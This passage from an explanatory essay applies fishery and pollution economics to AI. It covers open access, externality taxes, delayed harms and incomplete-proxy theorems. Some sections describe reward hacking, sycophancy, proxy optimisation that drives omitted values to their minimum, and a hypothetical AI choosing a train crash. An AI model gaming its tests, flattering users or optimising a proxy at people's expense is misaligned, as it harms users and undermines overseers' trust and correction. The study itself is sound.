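The same improvement would have helped the bay at an earlier stage. If q had started at 0.005, entry would have stopped at 800 tonnes and the catch would have been 64. Doubling q to 0.01 raises the lasting catch to 96. People who remember that gain have good reason to welcome another doubling, but it brings the catch back down to 64. Better technology increases an open-access catch until the stock falls to half of K, and reduces it after that.

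In the model, the second doubling eventually brings no net gain, because the bay loses 32 tonnes of lobster worth $320,000 and saves the same amount by running eight fewer boats. Under good management, the doubling would raise the largest possible yearly profit from $360,000 with 12 boats to $640,000 with 8. So the AI system nearly doubles what the community loses by having no rules. The model also assumes a fixed price, so it leaves out the higher prices buyers would have to pay as lobster became scarce.

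The doubling of q is an assumption here, but catchability does rise in real fisheries. *Technological development in fisheries management* estimates that better electronics, gear and engines have raised it by an average of 3.2% a year, which doubles it about every 22 years, and adds that managers often ignore this. Hannesson, Salvanes and Squires (2010), in *Technological Change and the Tragedy of the Commons*, studied 130 years of records from the Lofoten fishery in Norway and found that the decline of the fish stock had partly offset considerable technical progress. Productivity still rose, so the effect was weaker than the collapse in the invented bay.

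Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, simulated the world's fisheries to 2100, with catchability rising by 5% a year in some runs. Where regulation was weak, better technology kept profits up and held the global catch steady for a time while fish stocks kept shrinking. The model's assumptions are coarse, including one price for all fish everywhere, but the runs show a practical danger in that profit and catch, the figures people watch, can look healthy during the years when regulators could most easily act.

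### One owner instead of many

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that giving a fishery to a single owner may not save the fish, even though the owner bears the cost of overfishing. An owner who takes one lobster too many this year has fewer to sell next year, whereas an extra boat in a shared bay imposes that cost on others. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, call Clark's influence on the subject revolutionary, though Munro was also his co-author.

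Suppose first that catching fish costs almost nothing. The owner can leave another tonne in the water, where it adds r(1 − 2X/K) tonnes to each year's growth, or sell it and invest the money at a yearly rate d, which is the owner's discount rate. The owner does best when the two returns are equal, which gives

X = (K/2)(1 − d/r)

In the bay, an owner with a discount rate of 5% keeps about 438 tonnes of lobsters and catches 98 a year, close to the maximum of 100. At 20%, the owner keeps 250 tonnes and catches 75 a year. At 40% or more, the owner sells all the lobsters and invests the proceeds, because the stock can grow no faster than the invested money. For a species whose population can grow by only 4% a year, an ordinary discount rate of 5% is enough to make extinction the most profitable plan. The owner who follows that plan has not made a mistake, and a better AI system would only carry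 it out faster.

An insecure owner behaves like an impatient one. A 10% chance each year that the government will cancel the licence adds roughly ten percentage points to the rate at which the owner discounts future catches. If a species has a maximum growth rate, r, of 10%, a secure owner with a discount rate of 5% keeps the stock at a quarter of its carrying capacity, K, while an insecure owner, whose rate is 15%, keeps none of it.

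Real fishing does cost money, and each tonne costs more to catch as the fish thin out. This gives the owner a second reason to keep a large stock. If b stands for c/(pq), the stock at which open access stops, the full rule is

r(1 − 2X/K) + b × r(1 − X/K)/(X − b) = d

The first term is the extra growth from leaving a tonne in the water, and the second is the saving on future fishing costs. Solving the rule for the invented bay gives these stocks, in tonnes:

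| Catchability | Open access | Owner with d = 50% | Owner with d = 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| q = 0.01 | 400 | 539 | 675 |
| q = 0.02 | 200 | 341 | 560 |
| Catching costs almost nothing | close to 0 | 0 | 438 |

At today's costs even the very impatient owner keeps more than half of K, which is essentially the optimists' case. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, studied four fisheries, including one for the slow-growing orange roughy, and found that the most profitable stock in each was larger than the stock that gives the biggest catch. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, answered that the fear of extinction under private ownership was "regrettably, not baseless". The optimists' reply, *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources: Comment*, maintained that one cannot presume extinction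 even when fish grow slowly and the owner discounts heavily.

The two camps disagree mostly about how fast costs rise as fish become scarce. Sinn (1982) had already shown that, on Gordon's assumption about costs, even a species that grows very slowly should survive. That assumption fits fish that swim in dense schools poorly, because a boat that finds a school can fill its nets cheaply even when few schools remain. An AI system that made scattered fish as easy to find as schooling ones would add more species to this category. Down the middle column of the table, the impatient owner's figure falls from 539 tonnes to zero, although the owner's impatience stays the same, because the AI system removes the high costs that had protected the lobsters.

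In the right-hand column, a patient and secure owner with the same AI system still keeps 560 tonnes, nearly three times what open access leaves, and makes more money than before. Such an owner would also benefit from better forecasts of how the stock will grow, so a more capable optimiser can conserve if its owner bears the future losses. However, the stock level that is most profitable for the owner still falls from 675 tonnes to 560, and the owner has no reason to consider the seals that eat lobster or people who want the species to survive. Cropper showed in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that if a species needs a minimum number to survive and the stock is already small enough, an owner may profit most from wiping it out, whatever the discount rate. An owner who takes over after decades of open access may inherit a stock that small.

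Ownership also has to be enforceable. Banzhaf (2026) lists the cost of monitoring and enforcing property rights as one of three known exceptions to the rule that private property is more efficient than open access. His example is the open range of the American West, which may have been the best arrangement until barbed wire made fences cheap. AI that recognises fishing boats in satellite images might similarly make fishing rights cheaper to enforce. But Copeland and Taylor find in their model of resource-rich countries that general technological progress tends to undermine property-rights institutions. This makes sense because better equipment lets a poacher take more in one night. AI's net effect on fishing rights probably depends on whether the coastguard or the poachers get the better software.

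### The coal mine with numbers

Private ownership doesn't solve the main problem with coal. A coal company usually owns its seam already, but most of the harm comes from dust, smoke and carbon dioxide, and the company doesn't pay for that harm.

The following figures are illustrative. Coal sells for $70 a tonne. A mine digs 1.0 million tonnes a year at a cost of $60 a tonne, and each tonne does $150 of damage to people who neither buy nor sell the coal. An AI system then cuts the cost to $50 a tonne. Seams that were too expensive to mine become profitable, and output rises to 1.5 million tonnes a year.

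| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Output (million tonnes) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Company's profit ($ million) | 10 | 30 |
| Damage to others ($ million) | 150 | 225 |
| Net social loss ($ million) | 140 | 195 |

The company's profit triples, but society as a whole is $55 million a year worse off. If the mine had kept digging 1.0 million tonnes, the lower cost would have cut the net loss by $10 million, to $130 million. The added harm comes from greater output. Each extra tonne uses $50 of labour and machinery and does $150 of damage to produce coal worth $70, a net loss of $130, so the extra half a million tonnes lose society $65 million. The AI system would have left society better off if output had risen by less than about 77,000 tonnes.

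This assumes that all the extra coal adds to what the world burns. Some of it would probably displace coal from other mines that were barely breaking even. If only 133,000 of the extra 500,000 tonnes were a net addition, the extra damage would be $20 million, equal to the company's extra profit. The earlier question of whether holding back makes any difference therefore depends on the whole market and can't be answered from one mine's accounts.

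The conclusion doesn't depend heavily on the $150 figure, because with these outputs and costs the AI system makes society worse off whenever the damage exceeds $40 a tonne. The International Monetary Fund defines a fuel's "efficient" price as its supply cost plus the damage it does and the usual sales tax. In the diesel example in the IMF's *Fossil Fuel Subsidies*, a litre costs 50 cents to supply and does 60 cents of outside damage, but drivers pay 35 cents. *IMF Fossil Fuel Subsidies Data* (Black, Liu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 80% of the coal consumed worldwide in 2022 sold for less than half its efficient price. If coal sold at $70 covers its supply cost but is less than half its efficient price, that efficient price is above $140, and the uncharged cost, nearly all of it damage, is above roughly $70. The estimate therefore doesn't confirm $150, but it does put the damage from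 most coal well above $40. The same work estimates that charging efficient prices for all fossil fuels would prevent 1.6 million deaths a year from local air pollution, so a good part of the harm falls on people alive now. The rest, from warming, falls largely on later generations.

### Taxes, quotas and liability

The classic remedy is a tax equal to the damage, called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou. With a tax of $150 a tonne, the AI-run mine would have to spend $200 to produce coal that sells for $70, so it would close, and society would be $195 million a year better off. The tax also changes the effect of better technology. Suppose a cleaner mine did only $15 of damage a tonne and paid a $15 tax. It would lose money at the old digging cost of $60 but make money at $50, when the coal is worth more than its full cost, including the damage. When the tax equals the damage,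 the AI system expands the mine only if society gains from the expansion.

In the lobster bay, the tax has to rise as fishing technology improves. At the original catchability, a tax of about $4,300 a tonne would hold the stock at its most profitable level of 700 tonnes. After catchability doubles, the same tax leaves only 350 tonnes, and the right tax is about $6,700. Scherrer and Galbraith reach a similar conclusion for the whole world. If catchability keeps rising, regulators have to become steadily more effective just to prevent overfishing.

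Limits on quantity differ in the same respect. Suppose the authorities license only 12 boats. When q doubles, those 12 boats stay within the limit but reduce the stock from 700 tonnes to 400, while the catch rises from 84 to 96 tonnes and profit from $360,000 to $480,000. A quota of 84 tonnes works much better because it limits the catch directly, however efficient the boats become. With the AI system, 6 boats could land the quota instead of 12, and the saving would be a real gain. Gordon's argument eventually led countries to introduce quotas that fishermen can buy and sell, so that the boats with the lowest costs do the fishing. For AI more generally, this suggests capping the harm itself wherever it is measurable, because a cap on the number of machines limits harm less as the machines improve.

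Liability makes the company pay its victims afterwards. This has the same effect as the tax if the company expects to pay the full $150 for every tonne. But victims have to know they have been harmed, prove who did it and afford a lawyer. If they recover a tenth of the damage, the company expects to pay $15 a tonne and keeps digging at a total cost of $65 a tonne. It may also be unable to pay. Its annual profit of $30 million would not cover the $225 million of damage it does each year, and its owners can lose no more than they put in.

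Liability can also discourage useful products. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability for them. Some of the abandoned implants may have been dangerous, but a company that can't predict what it will owe may give up on good products as well as bad ones.

Aligning an AI system with its operator does not address costs that fall on others. Korinek and Balwit propose much the same tools for social alignment, with a few additions. They would begin with impact assessments like those that governments require before an airport or pipeline is built, because an operator may not know about a harm and has little reason to look for it. They favour bans where almost any amount of an activity is too much, which campaigners argue is true of using weapons that kill without human oversight. They favour taxes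 where some of the activity is worth having, such as tracking people's behaviour, which invades privacy but also has uses. The revenue can go to whoever bears the harm. They also include informal norms, such as what engineers are willing to build and customers to buy, though they think these work better on people than on corporations.

They would also place some rules on the AI systems themselves, as well as on whoever runs them. An AI system that decides on loans can be easier to check for bias than a hundred loan officers, so automation sometimes makes an old rule enforceable for the first time. It can also make new rules necessary. Before AI made surveillance cheap, it took a team of detectives for each suspect, and this expense protected people's privacy much as the cost of fishing protected the lobsters. Governments kept surveillance for important cases, and nobody needed a law against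 watching everyone.

### When the damage becomes known late

To set the coal tax at the right rate, the government must already know the damage. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a useful technology whose damage may become known only after people have come to depend on it. One of its examples is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to withdraw even after they had clearly harmed learning.

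In the model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. There is some probability, μ, that the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, the news arrives at an average rate of λ a year. A sector that is already using the technology then has a probability η of being unable to go back, and suffers damage of δ times what the technology produces for as long as it is stuck. When the two technologies suit every sector equally well, society should switch a sector over only if

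Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(d − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(d − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are what the new and old technologies produce, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and d is society's discount rate. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and traps the sector, and the bracket is the present value of what the sector would then lose.

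Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial probability of a disaster that would take 20 years on average to appear, a 50% chance of getting stuck with the new technology, and damage of between one and five times output. They use a 4% discount rate and 2% annual growth for the old technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is still coming, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, their condition implies that society should adopt it first in the sectors where it could do least harm, reaching only about 3% of sectors after 20 years, 29% after 30, and all of them after around 40.

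If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology's power. Being stuck for ever is as bad as 71 years of today's damage at 2.6% growth, and as bad as 500 years of it at 3.8%. Waiting also loses little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. This result holds only when a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces. For smaller damage, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption, as one would expect.

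Private firms adopt a new technology too early because each counts only the part of the damage it will bear. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation produced with AI could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for a social media platform, so the platform may be among the first to adopt when it ought to be among the last. A tax can correct this if it differs by sector. In a sector where a disaster would do damage worth four times output and the firm would bear half of it, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives an initial tax of 71% of the new technology's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the tax falls to 30%. A single tax for all sectors can slow adoption but can't change its order. To change the order, they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a record elsewhere, while letting firms in safer sectors decide freely whether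 to adopt it.

Acemoglu and Lensman describe their paper as a first attempt and say that its parameters are hugely uncertain, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than advice. An especially important assumption in their model is that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If harms show up only in use, nobody learns about them by waiting. Gans therefore argues, in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, for more small-scale experiments that could reveal harm while it can still be limited. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might help in this way. Both approaches keep most of the economy able to reverse course until people know more. Experiments are the better choice for harms that appear within a year or two, such as pupils learning less, but they would reveal little about a harm that takes a generation to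 develop.

### What breaks the remedies

Every remedy needs somebody to measure the harm. Coal's harm is relatively easy to measure because doctors and climate scientists have studied its effects for decades, but nobody can say how much an hour of a polarising feed harms the reader's neighbours. Even fish are hard to count, and according to Scherrer and Galbraith, scientists have assessed only the stocks that supply about half of the reported world catch, and the rest are probably in worse condition. A government can still tax an unmeasured harm, but it has to guess the rate, and the company that knows most about the harm benefits if the guess is low.

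Victims who are not yet born cannot sue, so liability does little to protect them. A tax can include their losses, but its size depends on the discount rate. For a tonne of coal that does $100 of damage a century from now, the tax would be $24.90 at Stern's rate and $1.48 at Nordhaus's. The company in the coal example makes $20 a tonne, so the first tax would close the mine and the second would have little effect on it. Private ownership sometimes protects future generations, because an elderly owner can sell the lobster bay for more if it is full of lobsters, but nobody can buy or sell next century's climate in the same way.

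A country's rules also apply only within its borders. If one country taxes its mine out of business and mines abroad replace every tonne, it has given up $30 million of profit, and the world burns as much coal as before. Two countries that share a migrating fish stock are like the two boats in the bay, since each gains by catching the fish the other leaves. Korinek and Balwit accept that rules made country by country may not be enough for AI, because countries compete, above all in military technology. Many governments don't charge for the damage even within their own territory. *Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in 2024 governments spent $725 billion, or 0.6% of world output, on keeping fossil fuel prices below the cost of supply, not counting any damage.

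## Mathematical models of objectives that leave something out

An AI system can do harm even when the people who set its objective care about everything it damages, because they could not measure some of those things or did not think to include them. Almost every objective omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model simple enough to check by hand to show when an omission becomes harmful.

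The model describes the world by L attributes, such as revenue or clean air, and people want each of them to be higher. Utility, U, rises with every attribute. Resources are finite, so the attributes can't all be high at once. A state s of the world is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound. A person gives a machine a proxy for U that contains only J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L. The machine moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible. The model assumes nothing about how the machine does this.

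### The two theorems

According to Theorem 1, if the machine settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. Suppose the machine has settled while clean air, which the proxy omits, is still above its minimum. Making the air slightly dirtier would free some of the shared resource, which the machine could use to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, such as revenue. This would raise the proxy, so the machine cannot have settled. Because clean air has no weight in the proxy, the machine would accept any loss of it for even a tiny gain in revenue.

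Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that losing an omitted attribute need not be bad, since people may be happy to give it up. Theorem 2 gives two conditions for real harm. The first is that for every level of utility u, however low, the set of feasible states (C(s) ≤ 0) with U(s) ≥ u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any one direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall below a threshold that depends on u and on the proxy. Utility then ends up at or below u for any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it contains. If the proxy reaches its upper limit only now and then, the guarantee is weaker, and utility may recover between falls.

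The theorem also holds in reverse. If the set isn't compact for some u, at least one incomplete proxy escapes the guarantee.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. Ordinary diminishing returns are enough to make the set compact, as long as each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows. This result assumes that U and C are each sums of separate contributions from the attributes, and that the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never get close to zero.

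### A feed that improves and then gets worse

One worked example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each of the four gets a score, and utility is the sum of the scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on a screen. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy that the system optimizes.

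Suppose the feed starts in chronological order, with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7. The squares of these scores already add up to the limit of 100, so raising the first two scores requires lowering the other two.

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
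| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, and utility rises with it for about the first two-thirds of that climb. A company that surveyed its users during that stretch would correctly find that a higher proxy goes with a better feed. But diversity falls faster as revenue grows. At the start, it falls by a seventh of a point per point of revenue gained. When revenue reaches 5, it falls by a whole point per point gained, and at 7, by seven points. Utility drops by 1.9 points over the last 0.14 points of the proxy's rise, which are about 1% of the total.

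Early results are therefore misleading, because they come from the part of the path where the omitted attributes are plentiful and losing some of them does little harm. An objective that is safe with a weak optimiser can also be harmful with a strong one. If a ranking system could raise the first two scores only to 4, utility would be 19.7, and the system's owners might reasonably conclude that their metric was sound. Better software would then push the scores past the point where utility peaks, and utility would fall without anyone changing the objective, much as the lobster catch rose after the first doubling of catch per boat and fell after the second.

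Adding one more attribute to the proxy makes a large difference here. If the proxy also included diversity, the feed would end with three scores of 5.77 and a well-being score of zero. Its utility would be 17.3, higher than the chronological feed's but lower than the best feed's. With only revenue in the proxy, utility would end at 10.

Strictly, the example doesn't meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does. A well-being score of −3 would add 9 to the sum of squares, so driving well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Utility therefore stops falling at 14.1. For utility to fall without limit, lowering some attribute must keep freeing resources, as it would if a factory could always dump another load of waste into a river.

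### When the omitted attribute lies in the future

The attributes don't have to exist at the same time. One could be this year's coal, and another could be the groundwater under the mine in thirty years. A system whose objective contains only this year's coal gives the groundwater no weight, and Theorem 1 applies if spoiling the water makes coal cheaper to dig.

Owners who discount the future still give it a small weight, and in this example even a rough allowance for the future prevents most of the damage. Suppose that diversity and well-being in the feed are benefits that arrive in 78 years. At a discount rate of 3%, their weight is about 0.1. An owner who maximised the discounted total would settle at 7.04 for each of the first two scores and 0.70 for each of the others, for an undiscounted total of 15.5, slightly below the starting point. If the benefits were only 23 years away, their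 weight would be about a half and the undiscounted total would be 19.0.

An objective can give some weight to every attribute and still lead to a bad outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that contain everything people care about but trade one thing against another at the wrong rate. They imagine an AI system that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant, with an objective that rises with both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. They prove that some objective of this kind leads the system to sacrifice satisfaction completely and serve as many cheap meals as it can. More generally, for any outcome where one attribute can't rise without another falling, some wrongly weighted objective makes that outcome the best. But they prove only that such objectives exist, and don't estimate how likely training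 is to produce one. In the feed, at least, getting the weights half wrong lowers utility by only about a point.

### The same problem with human workers

Economists had already found this problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters said teachers would work harder, but opponents said they would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered.

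Suppose a school can measure the teaching of basic skills perfectly but can't measure the teaching of higher-order thinking, and that teachers do some of the latter without extra pay. The best reward for a unit of basic teaching is then

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the school of an extra unit of basic teaching, and B₂ is the value of an extra unit of higher-order teaching. C₁₂ is how much harder each kind of teaching becomes for the teacher as the teacher does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder higher-order teaching becomes as the teacher does more of it. If both kinds are worth $10 a unit and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 1/2, the school should pay $5 for a unit of basic teaching. If doing more of one makes the other easier, so that the ratio is −1/2, the school should pay $15. Rewarding measurable work is therefore much safer when it doesn't compete with work that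 can't be measured.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home owner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would draw all of the builder's attention to speed. This result assumes that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how to divide it between speed and care.

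They also consider the case where the unmeasured task is looking after an asset whose value lies in later years, such as a machine or customers' goodwill. An employee paid by output will neglect the machine, so the employer does better to pay a fixed wage. A contractor who owns the machine bears the loss from neglecting it, and so can safely have strong incentives. Fast-food chains at the time fitted this pattern. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay.

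A fixed wage relies on what workers will do without being pushed, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a system that learns from rewards. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model it by assuming that a share λ of an AI system's behaviour follows its tests and the rest follows what its designers want. They prove that if the system has a fixed budget of effort and λ is above zero, it puts too little effort into qualities that no test covers. Their examples include sycophancy, which arises if raters can't reliably tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake.

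This distortion can be small even if it is, as Wang and Huang say, structural rather than a correctable bug. Suppose two qualities are equally important, only one has a test, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. At λ = 0.1, the system puts 55% of its effort into the tested quality and loses about 0.1% of the possible value. At λ = 0.5 it puts in 80% and loses 5%, and at λ = 0.9 it puts in 99% and loses 23%.

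They also argue that AI agents make matters worse, because the possible interactions between tools multiply faster than anyone can test them. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. The worry is fair, but one good test of the finished job can catch faults in many pairs at once.

### Where the theorems stop applying

Theorem 1 depends on the machine being able to raise some attributes by lowering others. If dirtier air frees nothing that the machine can use, polluting doesn't help it meet its objective. Attributes may also rise together, as when better conversations on a feed make the community happier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves this possibility out because its machine can change each attribute separately.

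Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, looks more closely at when maximising a proxy does harm. Sometimes the same choice maximises both the proxy and true utility. For example, if a person's utility is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and neither attribute can fall below zero, a machine that maximises y alone puts the whole budget into y, which also maximises the person's utility.

Neth also finds that Theorem 2 is weaker than it seems. It shows only that the outcome would be terrible if the omitted attribute could fall far enough, and the lower bound may stop the damage before then. In one example, people value happiness and beauty equally, and a machine maximises happiness alone until beauty reaches zero and happiness about 4.25. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if both began at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both began at 2.

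In another respect, the theorem's assumptions are too strong. Compactness rules out every utility function with a lower bound, so the theorem doesn't cover anyone who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get. One example is someone who regards human extinction as the worst possible outcome and gives it a finite value. Neth shows that the same kind of damage can still happen in such cases, so compactness isn't really what separates harmful proxies from harmless ones.

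Neither theorem shows how soon the harm arrives. A machine could make everyone better off for a century before the harm begins. This is a serious gap in a claim about long-run harm, and only evidence about particular systems can fill it.

A machine that stops optimising early also avoids the problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation for this reason. Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilisers*, systems that choose at random from, say, the best tenth of the available actions instead of always taking the best one.

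Their railway example shows both the appeal and the weakness of this idea. A junction has four possible settings, and an AI system values three of them exactly as the operators do. It gives its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. A full optimiser always chooses the crash, while a quantiliser that picks at random from the top half chooses it half the time. Quantilisers help most when disasters are rare among the highly rated actions, but with only four settings, the crash is one of the two in the top half.

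### Limiting impact and updating the objective

The first of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies is to make the machine hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, since nothing else has changed. But this requires stopping the machine from affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept is hard. The remedy can also leave the machine with nothing to do. The chronological feed already uses its whole budget, so with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and engagement quality can't both rise above 1.

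The second remedy is for a person to check the world at regular intervals and update the proxy or switch the machine off. If the machine might waste resources without limit, the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that it is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. They also assume that U and C are smooth, with U concave and C convex, which rules out increasing returns. By Theorem 3, if the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, utility rises as long as the machine stays close to where it started. Once it has moved some distance, the person chooses the proxy's attributes again.

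In the feed, the sensitivity of an attribute with score s is 1/(2s), so a score of 1 has seven times the sensitivity of a score of 7. The designers would begin with revenue and engagement quality, as before, and stop when the scores reach 5, where all four sensitivities are equal and utility peaks at 20. The two remedies also work together. If the designers put one of the most sensitive and one of the least sensitive attributes into the proxy and hold the rest fixed, revenue and diversity first move from 1 and 7 to 5 each, and then engagement quality and well-being do the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this combined method reaches the best feasible state.

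Updating requires the designers to know how well the community is doing, but they left well-being out of the proxy because they couldn't measure it. Updating works if people can judge an attribute every few months, even without a formula for it, but it works badly for slow harms. If news about well-being arrives two years late, and the machine takes two years to push the first two scores from 5 to 7, utility will be back at 16 before anyone learns that it has peaked.

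The machine must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere with their ability to correct it. Someone must want to stop, but an owner who cares only about private gain would see the same figures and continue, because revenue rises by 40% between 5 and 7.

### Users who want one thing now and another later

In this model, people know what they want, but the proxy fails to capture it. Recommendation systems face a further problem because people's behaviour may be a poor guide to what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may refill it out of kindness while the guest hopes somebody will take it away.

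They model each user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, as long as it still wants more.
- W is what system 2 could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
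- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this *moreishness*.

A session has two phases. System 2 enjoys the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. It would then like to leave, but it can't do so until an item fails to hook system 1, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. The user's expected benefit S and the expected length of the session T are therefore

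S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user views five items and gains 5. At p = 0.5, the user views six items and gains 4. At p = 0.8, the user views nine items and gains only 1. At about p = 0.83, sessions reach ten items and the gain falls to zero, and just above that point the user deletes the app. A platform that measured only session length would see engagement double and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the user as going "cold turkey", and prove that when only moreishness varies, the design with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

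A platform could also reach ten items by making its content worth more of the user's time. With q = 0.9 and no moreishness, sessions average ten items and the user gains 10. The average length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell a user who gains 10 from one who gains nothing.

This can happen even if the platform wants only to make its users happy, as the model assumes. Removing the profit motive would therefore not be enough to prevent it, although a company that earns money from each item has more reason not to investigate.

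Moreishness isn't always bad. If content that is harder to put down is also more enjoyable on reflection, so that v = 2 + p, the user's benefit rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at p = 0.55. Engagement keeps growing until p reaches about 0.9, by which point the benefit has fallen to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the design with the most engagement can be worse for users than the best design only if it is more moreish or if it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. When nothing is very moreish and all items have about the same value, maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as possible.

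A platform can find out which situation it is in by surveying its users. If they report less satisfaction after long sessions than after medium ones, the content is probably valuable but too moreish, and breaks can help. Suppose p = 0.8 and the platform replaces one item in ten with a break that has no value and no pull. Sessions shrink from 9 items to about 7.6, and the user's gain rises from 1 to 1.4. On a feed without moreishness, the same breaks would reduce the gain from 5 to 4.

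The model probably understates how much platforms can harm their users. In the model, users correctly predict how much a visit will benefit them and stay away if it would harm them, so on average the platform never leaves them worse off. Real users who misjudge the benefit could lose a good deal. The model also leaves out the effect of past use on later cravings and any harm to people who don't use the platform.

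### Language models trained on immediate approval

Developers train language models partly on people's approval. Raters compare two answers, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Denton and colleagues call this training myopic. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, its objective omits attributes such as users' later skills and relationships.

Denton and colleagues look for such attributes in four areas: thinking, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of identity and control over their lives. A chatbot that takes your side after a quarrel is comforting but may make you less willing to apologise. An assistant that finishes your work saves you time but may weaken the expertise you need to check what it produces. Some losses would fall on other people. For example, people who once worked out answers and shared them may contribute less to common knowledge when they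 can ask an AI instead.

These cases differ from the bowl of crisps because even a thoughtful rater comparing two answers may have no idea which one will leave the user more capable next year. Asking people what they want on reflection helps with impulsiveness, but it can't supply information that doesn't exist yet. Getting that information requires following users over time, as researchers have begun to do in randomised trials.

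A longer time horizon isn't enough if the measure is still wrong. Denton and colleagues describe how recommendation systems moved from counting clicks to "long-term value", which platforms mostly measured by whether users kept coming back. But people come back to things they can't give up as well as things they value. Training on written principles reduces the dependence on approval, but Denton and colleagues note that answers are still generally judged one at a time.

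Their paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and it doesn't test whether a longer-term objective would produce a better model. They also accept that training isn't the only cause of these harms, and that AI can help people in the long run, for instance by letting them practise a difficult conversation. The theorems suggest looking first at tasks where helping the user now may harm them later. A correct answer about train times probably does no later harm, but a finished essay may take away practice that the student needed. Even there the trade-off depends on design, as with the mathematics tutor that gave hints instead of solutions.

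### Whether this is paternalism

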